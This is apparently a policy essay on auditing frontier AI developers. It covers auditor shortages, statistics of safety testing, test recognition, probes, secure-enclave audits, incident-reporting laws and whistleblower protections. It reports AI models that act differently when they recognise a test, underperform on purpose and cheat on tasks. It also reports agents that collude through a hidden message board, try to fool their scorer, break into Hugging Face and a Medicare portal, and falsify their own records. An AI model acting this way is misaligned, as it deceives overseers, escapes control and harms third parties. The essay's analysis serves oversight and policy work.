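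More money will not quickly solve this. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR described strong interest from candidates and several good hires, but Barnes has since said METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite its funding. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people capable of evaluating frontier models already work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

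Developers can also hire their critics. Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics and philosophy. Access to unreleased models may be an even stronger attraction. Dean Ball, a co-author of the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI.

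A rough calculation shows how short the supply of auditors is. Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to study one group of risks. Keeping a team of that size all year at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would take 36 people, equal to most of METR's staff. A full audit would cover many more risks. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI.

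The shortage of qualified auditors also weakens the remedies. A regulator can't assign auditors at random if only one is qualified, and every expert who does back-checks is unavailable for a first audit. Legislators could start with the few largest developers, as Illinois has done, and expand as more people are trained.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Even a well-funded, independent auditor depends on the company's employees to explain what the records mean. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

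Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

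Balesni said a manager told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

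OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' open letter did not mention. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

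Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers dispute its account. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee who handles confidential files for an auditor has many chances to make a mistake. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more guarded. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. An auditor may then hear only what managers have approved, even if nobody refuses an interview. As a precaution, the audit contract could state which topics staff may discuss and require the company to give written reasons before disciplining anyone over contact with the auditor.

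On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which prevent OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence that only its staff can provide. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

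## What tests cannot show, and technical ways to check more

Even an independent, well-paid auditor who is free to question anyone at the company may have only a few thousand test results from which to judge a model that answers millions of requests a day. Statistically, the auditor can conclude only so much from those results, and even less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

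### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 requests like those its customers make and gets no dangerous answers. The true failure rate might be zero, or low enough for 10,000 tests to miss.

If the chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A chatbot with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of *n* tests.

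If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers is about 0.03%. At 10 million customer requests a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million tests, again with no dangerous answers.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor made the 10,000 tests by rewording 100 questions 100 times each, and the chatbot treats every wording alike, the tests are worth little more than 100 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3%. The tests must also resemble real use. The auditor needs separate tests for attackers, who don't send typical requests but keep changing a request until something works.

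For the limit to hold, the model must also behave the same way in tests as it does with customers. Suppose it recognises 8,000 of the 10,000 tests and answers more carefully in those. Only the other 2,000 are evidence of how it answers customers, so the limit rises to 3/2,000, or 15,000 dangerous answers a day. If it recognised every test, the clean record would set no limit.

### How often models recognise a test

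In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They gave the models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random record from a test as more test-like than a random record from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

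Developers have since released more capable models, which may be even better at spotting tests. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The researchers therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted.

Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during automated safety audits to see whether the model recognised tests without being prompted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post that quotes the company's system card, reports that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Reading a model's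 written reasoning would not catch all of this, since Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized".

A model can also underperform on purpose. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities normally suggests that the model cannot do the task, but the model might not have tried. More tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

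### Whether recognition changes behaviour

OpenAI researchers found that six models all did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in tests than in real use.

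The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Their guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because it took a genuine warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

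Other results fit more closely with the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

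These results make some of Anthropic's encouraging findings harder to interpret. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a model) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model.

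Some of the improvement might therefore come from the model recognising the test. Recognition probably doesn't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, and showed signs of test awareness less often. An estimate of how much recognition changed the results would help, and cheema criticises the system card for offering little or no such estimate.

The effect may also vary between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

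Evaluators have responded differently when models may know they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results with a warning. Its testers found that neither of two Claude models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that they could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed the models' behaviour. Publishing with a warning seems more useful than withholding an assessment, as long as anyone who quotes the result also quotes the warning.

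More realistic tests would reduce the problem. A tester can take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have a new model write its own. OpenAI researchers report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use. The simulations also predicted rates of misbehaviour before release. For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that had become much more or less common, they gave a better estimate than the previous model's record did. But a model can still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, as Infobae reports. An outside auditor would also need access to customers' conversations, and each simulation counts as only one test in the 3/*n* calculation.

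### The argument against relying on behaviour

Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even excellent tests could not fully provide it. Tests and red-teaming produce evidence about a model's outputs. A model that hid an objective throughout testing would leave the same record as a model without one, so an auditor could not use the record to tell them apart.

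The paper, published in May, calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper also accepts that behaviour is good evidence for many other claims. If a model correctly answers a hard question about weapons, it clearly has that knowledge, and testers can measure bias or resistance to errors in much the same way.

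The paper's logic is more convincing than its survey of the law. It examines 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks and concludes that the main ones assume more access than independent assessors usually get. It puts California's SB 53 in its worst category, but SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. The paper deliberately leaves out what would satisfy each law, and it checks only four of the 21 documents against the original text. The practical danger is that the public will hear that a model has no hidden objective when the company has only found no sign of one.

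One reply is that regulators rarely need proof of absence. Aviation authorities approve aircraft based on probabilities, and a developer could combine several kinds of evidence into a similar case. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with large computing budgets search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits have found models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody yet has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

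A better reply is to make safety depend less on the model's aims. Under an approach called AI control, the developer assumes that the model may be working against it and limits the damage the model could do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. An auditor can inspect and attack those limits directly. Seth and Sankarapu accept AI control as a complement, but point out that it protects people only while the limits hold. The break-outs of 2026 make that a serious qualification. Still, an auditor with a month to work would find the limits easier to check than the aims.

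### What internal activity and training records add

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity does not have to rely only on its answers. The simplest tool is a probe, a small statistical classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

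Those figures are impressive for a laboratory test, but a probe used at scale could raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day and one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive answers, but would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. A probe is therefore better for choosing which answers to investigate than for proving that a model is honest. It could expose a false claim that a model answered a set of questions candidly, but might miss deception unlike its training examples.

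Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The paper calls awareness of tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". An auditor with this kind of access could detect when a good score depended on the model recognising the test, but would miss the problem if the adjustment failed to remove that recognition.

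Training records show how a behaviour developed. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training to improve their abilities continued. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. An auditor who saw only the finished model could not have traced either change. The records could also expose a company's false claim that it never trained a model on the test questions, unless the company had left that training out of them.

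In another experiment, teams competed to find a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams that had the training data and tools for studying the model's internal activity did much better than a team that had neither. This supports giving auditors deeper access, though the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from each.

Methods for inspecting a model's internals are still unreliable. Individual neurons often help represent several unrelated ideas, and some popular techniques for separating those ideas have done worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines. A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring internal patterns that have little to do with its behaviour.

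Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary trial in which the developer must support a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of evidence. The developer must show that a probe detects the relevant requests, that disabling the parts of the model that seem responsible weakens its refusals, and, through a comparison, that the pattern emerged during safety training. An independent body sets the minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if the checks fail. If such trials didn't work, Seth and Sankarapu would want governments to ask developers for more modest claims.

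### Whether the public is using the model that the auditor tested

All this evidence concerns the model the auditor received. A company might later replace it with a cheaper version, or deploy the wrong file by mistake. Auditors have three main ways to check whether the deployed model is the one they received.

An auditor can most easily check whether the public service runs the tested model by comparing their outputs. The auditor sends both the same questions many times, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. This requires no special access to the public service. However, a new filter or a change to the chatbot's standing instructions can also alter the answers, so a difference is only a reason to investigate.

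A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model's weights produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The auditor records the hash during the test and asks to recalculate it later to check whether the weights have changed. This detects any change but doesn't show how much the model differs, and harmless compression changes the hash as completely as retraining does.

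Secure hardware can connect a fingerprint to a test. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner cannot read or alter the work inside. The chip can sign a record of which software ran, using a key that nobody can extract.

| Tool | False claim it would expose | False claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
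| Comparing outputs | "Customers still get the tested model," when most get one that answers noticeably differently | The same claim, when the change affects few customers or only rare questions |
| Fingerprint | "We have not changed the weights since the test" | "This is the file that answers our customers" |
| Signed record from an enclave | "This model got this score on this test" | "This score shows that the model is safe" |

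### An attestable audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that combines fingerprints and enclaves. It lets a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test without revealing the weights or the questions:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test software and questions.
2. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. Its chip signs a record of both.
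3. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and calculates an overall score.
5. The chip signs a record linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.
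6. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into a new enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the log and stops if they don't match.
7. Each customer receives an answer with a signed record linking it to the audited model. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can give the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

If the developer needs to compress a large model before the test, an enclave compresses it and signs a record linking the two versions, so the developer cannot substitute an unrelated model. The record does not prove that both versions behave alike.

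The researchers built a prototype that ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in Amazon enclaves, which use ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a difference of about 48 times, and the enclave was about 110 times slower. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled that cost, so switching away from a GPU raised the cost by a much larger multiple than the enclave did.

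At those rates, 10,000 tests with answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $290. They would take a month on one machine, compared with about seven hours on the GPU, though an auditor could use several machines at once. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test, from 58.9% uncompressed on the GPU to 51.4% in the enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with secure processing could cut the extra cost to about five times. The size of frontier models is a bigger obstacle. As of 2025, this technology could not spread a model across several GPUs, and in 2026 Seth and Sankarapu still considered secure enclaves impractical for the largest models.

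Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would let people choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

Until enclaves can hold frontier models, auditors will have to rely on simpler checks. They could calculate the fingerprint of the model's weights at the company's offices, inspect the records of which file its servers loaded, and compare outputs from ordinary customer accounts over the following months. They would also need to track the filters, instructions and tools around the model, because changes to these don't alter the fingerprint.

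## Incident reports and whistleblowers between audits

An auditor who comes once a year will miss most of what happens in a given week. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 and had lost their access by 13 July. If an auditor had finished work at OpenAI in June, the break-in might not have been examined until the next audit the following summer. Between audits, outsiders depend on incident reports that developers send to governments and on employees who speak up.

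### What developers must report, and how fast

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. In the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, the term covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
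2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision.

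The EU's Code of Practice uses the broader term "serious incident" and varies the deadline with the type of harm:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four situations above | The same four | The same four | Includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
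| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Learns of the incident | Has enough facts to reasonably believe it happened | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
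| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Voluntary, but supports AI Act duties in force since August 2025 |

California and Illinois also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. In California, a developer that is still working out whether its model deceived anyone could argue that it has not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished.

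The American reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies and adds a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It can add more information later if it chooses. Under the EU Code, a developer must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

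### Too few reports or too many

Three of the four American categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Read literally, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a frontier model and the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. Amendments in 2025 narrowed some of California's categories in this way, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But officials need a reporting system mainly for the near misses that come before a disaster, since they would probably hear about one that killed 50 people anyway.

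The fourth category doesn't require harm, but the developer has to judge whether the model was deceptive and whether the event shows a higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that answering those questions usually requires the information a report is supposed to produce.

A much broader definition could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. Frontier developers run tens of thousands of agents at a time, and agents often break minor rules. If every unauthorised action counted, one company could file thousands of reports in a week, and an official might easily overlook a serious one. But a moderately broader definition looks manageable. If OpenAI had filed a one-page report for each of the 80 or more losses of control cited in California's lawsuit, a few competent staff could have read them all.

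Arnold and Llerena suggest brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a few serious types. A company could report less urgent events periodically, so that engineers aren't filling in forms while trying to stop an attack. An agency would need the power to refine these categories as it learns which reports are useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

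### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of hidden data. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, reconstructs what the agents did in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a service they used to download software. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them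 for cheating. (OpenAI doesn't seem to have set up that check, so the cheating would probably have worked.) The agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

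On 20 July, OpenAI linked agent activity to the attack on Hugging Face. An alert the day before had led its staff to investigate other agent activity, and the files they recovered included credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. Victims can't always identify an attacker themselves, which is a good reason to put the duty to report on developers. At a legislative hearing in August, a witness from the cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks said it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

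OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident. The last two columns below show when a report would have been due if each sign had been reportable:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response | 29 May | 10 June |
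| 27 June | Agents probing the research network during ExploitGym | Advised that the test need not stop | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the download service | Took it offline, fixed flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack | Contained the agents and told Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

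Under a 72-hour deadline, officials would have heard about the compromise of 5 July three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, they would have heard a week after the attack ended. A state agency probably could not have done much in three days. The shorter deadline might have helped more inside the company, because someone senior would have had to read and sign the report. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

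### What METR was allowed to see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

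OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, the company provided a much fuller set. Wijk and colleagues estimate they ended up with just over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, making it appear that they had run a different command. All the examples found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more successful tampering. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

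The agreed scope left out much of what a regulator would want to know. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who praised the work but said it hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

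OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The amount of data was probably a bigger problem than the redactions. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The investigators found several mistakes in its analysis and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

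Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about future invitations.

### Whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena had found it unclear whether the law applied.

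Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym measures hacking ability, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's evidence of falsified records, published on 26 August after Snow had testified, makes deception much easier to argue.

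The remaining condition is that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. A court could reasonably decide either way. The damage was limited and far below the law's threshold of $1 billion, but OpenAI's own report describes the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The company also notes that the agents lacked the safeguards in its public products, and that adding the standard ChatGPT setup can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer in tests.

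If the attack did qualify, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES by 4 August. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the deadline would have been 23 July, counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI announced the incident before both dates, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

The EU Code fits the facts better. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The duty to report is therefore clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack, than for the research model that carried out most of it.

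Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena note that a developer that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. A stricter law would reduce this disadvantage for companies that are open about their failures.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

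In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 would probably not have required a report, again because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to Cal OES, and the law doesn't require the state to tell a foreign government. It allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention victims or other countries. The Illinois list of recipients is almost the same. Under the EU Code, the developer would have had to report a serious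 breach within days, but to the AI Office in Brussels. None of these rules would have guaranteed that Australia heard sooner. The simplest remedy would be a separate duty to notify the owner of any system that a model enters without permission.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide anything.

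If that is right, these incidents were even further outside SB 53 than the Hugging Face attack, because the law's fourth category requires deception. The result would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force. A model that openly breaks into a hospital's computers by mistake may be just as dangerous as one that conceals what it did, yet under these definitions its developer wouldn't have to report it unless someone was hurt. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require deception, so it might have applied, subject to the same exemption for testing.

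### How many reports California has received

Cal OES has not published how many incident reports it has received. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where developers and the public can report incidents, but gives no count. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Illinois will not publish its first summary until 2029.

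Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her committee scheduled a hearing on the law's results for 27 October, listed as *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

The January summary may not answer the question, since the law allows it to include only anonymised and aggregated information. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that nothing met the definition or that companies failed to report. Cal OES could make the figure more useful by stating how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected as outside the law's scope.

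### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53.

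The company may not punish employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them.

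The Illinois General Assembly's text gives similar protection and extends it to reports made to the state emergency agency. SB 53's list of recipients leaves out Cal OES, the office that handles incident reports, so a California employee who used the public portal might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations to government agencies.

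Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn the attorney general on 7 July, when the company resumed its cyber tests two days after discovering the compromise. The engineer would first have to show that the job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might be difficult for someone who maintained servers. The danger would also have to involve possible harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably did not have to report the compromise, so its silence would not have broken the law. The engineer's best argument would be that OpenAI was ignoring its own safety framework, which SB 53 makes unlawful, but a cautious lawyer might well advise waiting.

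SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, and the 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors. The law also doesn't protect employees for talking to evaluators, although contact with METR was central to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

### Where secrecy still deters people

A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the attorney general, but it can stop them from telling a journalist, an evaluator or the company whose systems a model has entered. Employees may also fear contracts that a court would refuse to enforce, because few people want to pay a lawyer to find out whether the terms are valid. In 2024 Vox reported that former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped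 those terms.

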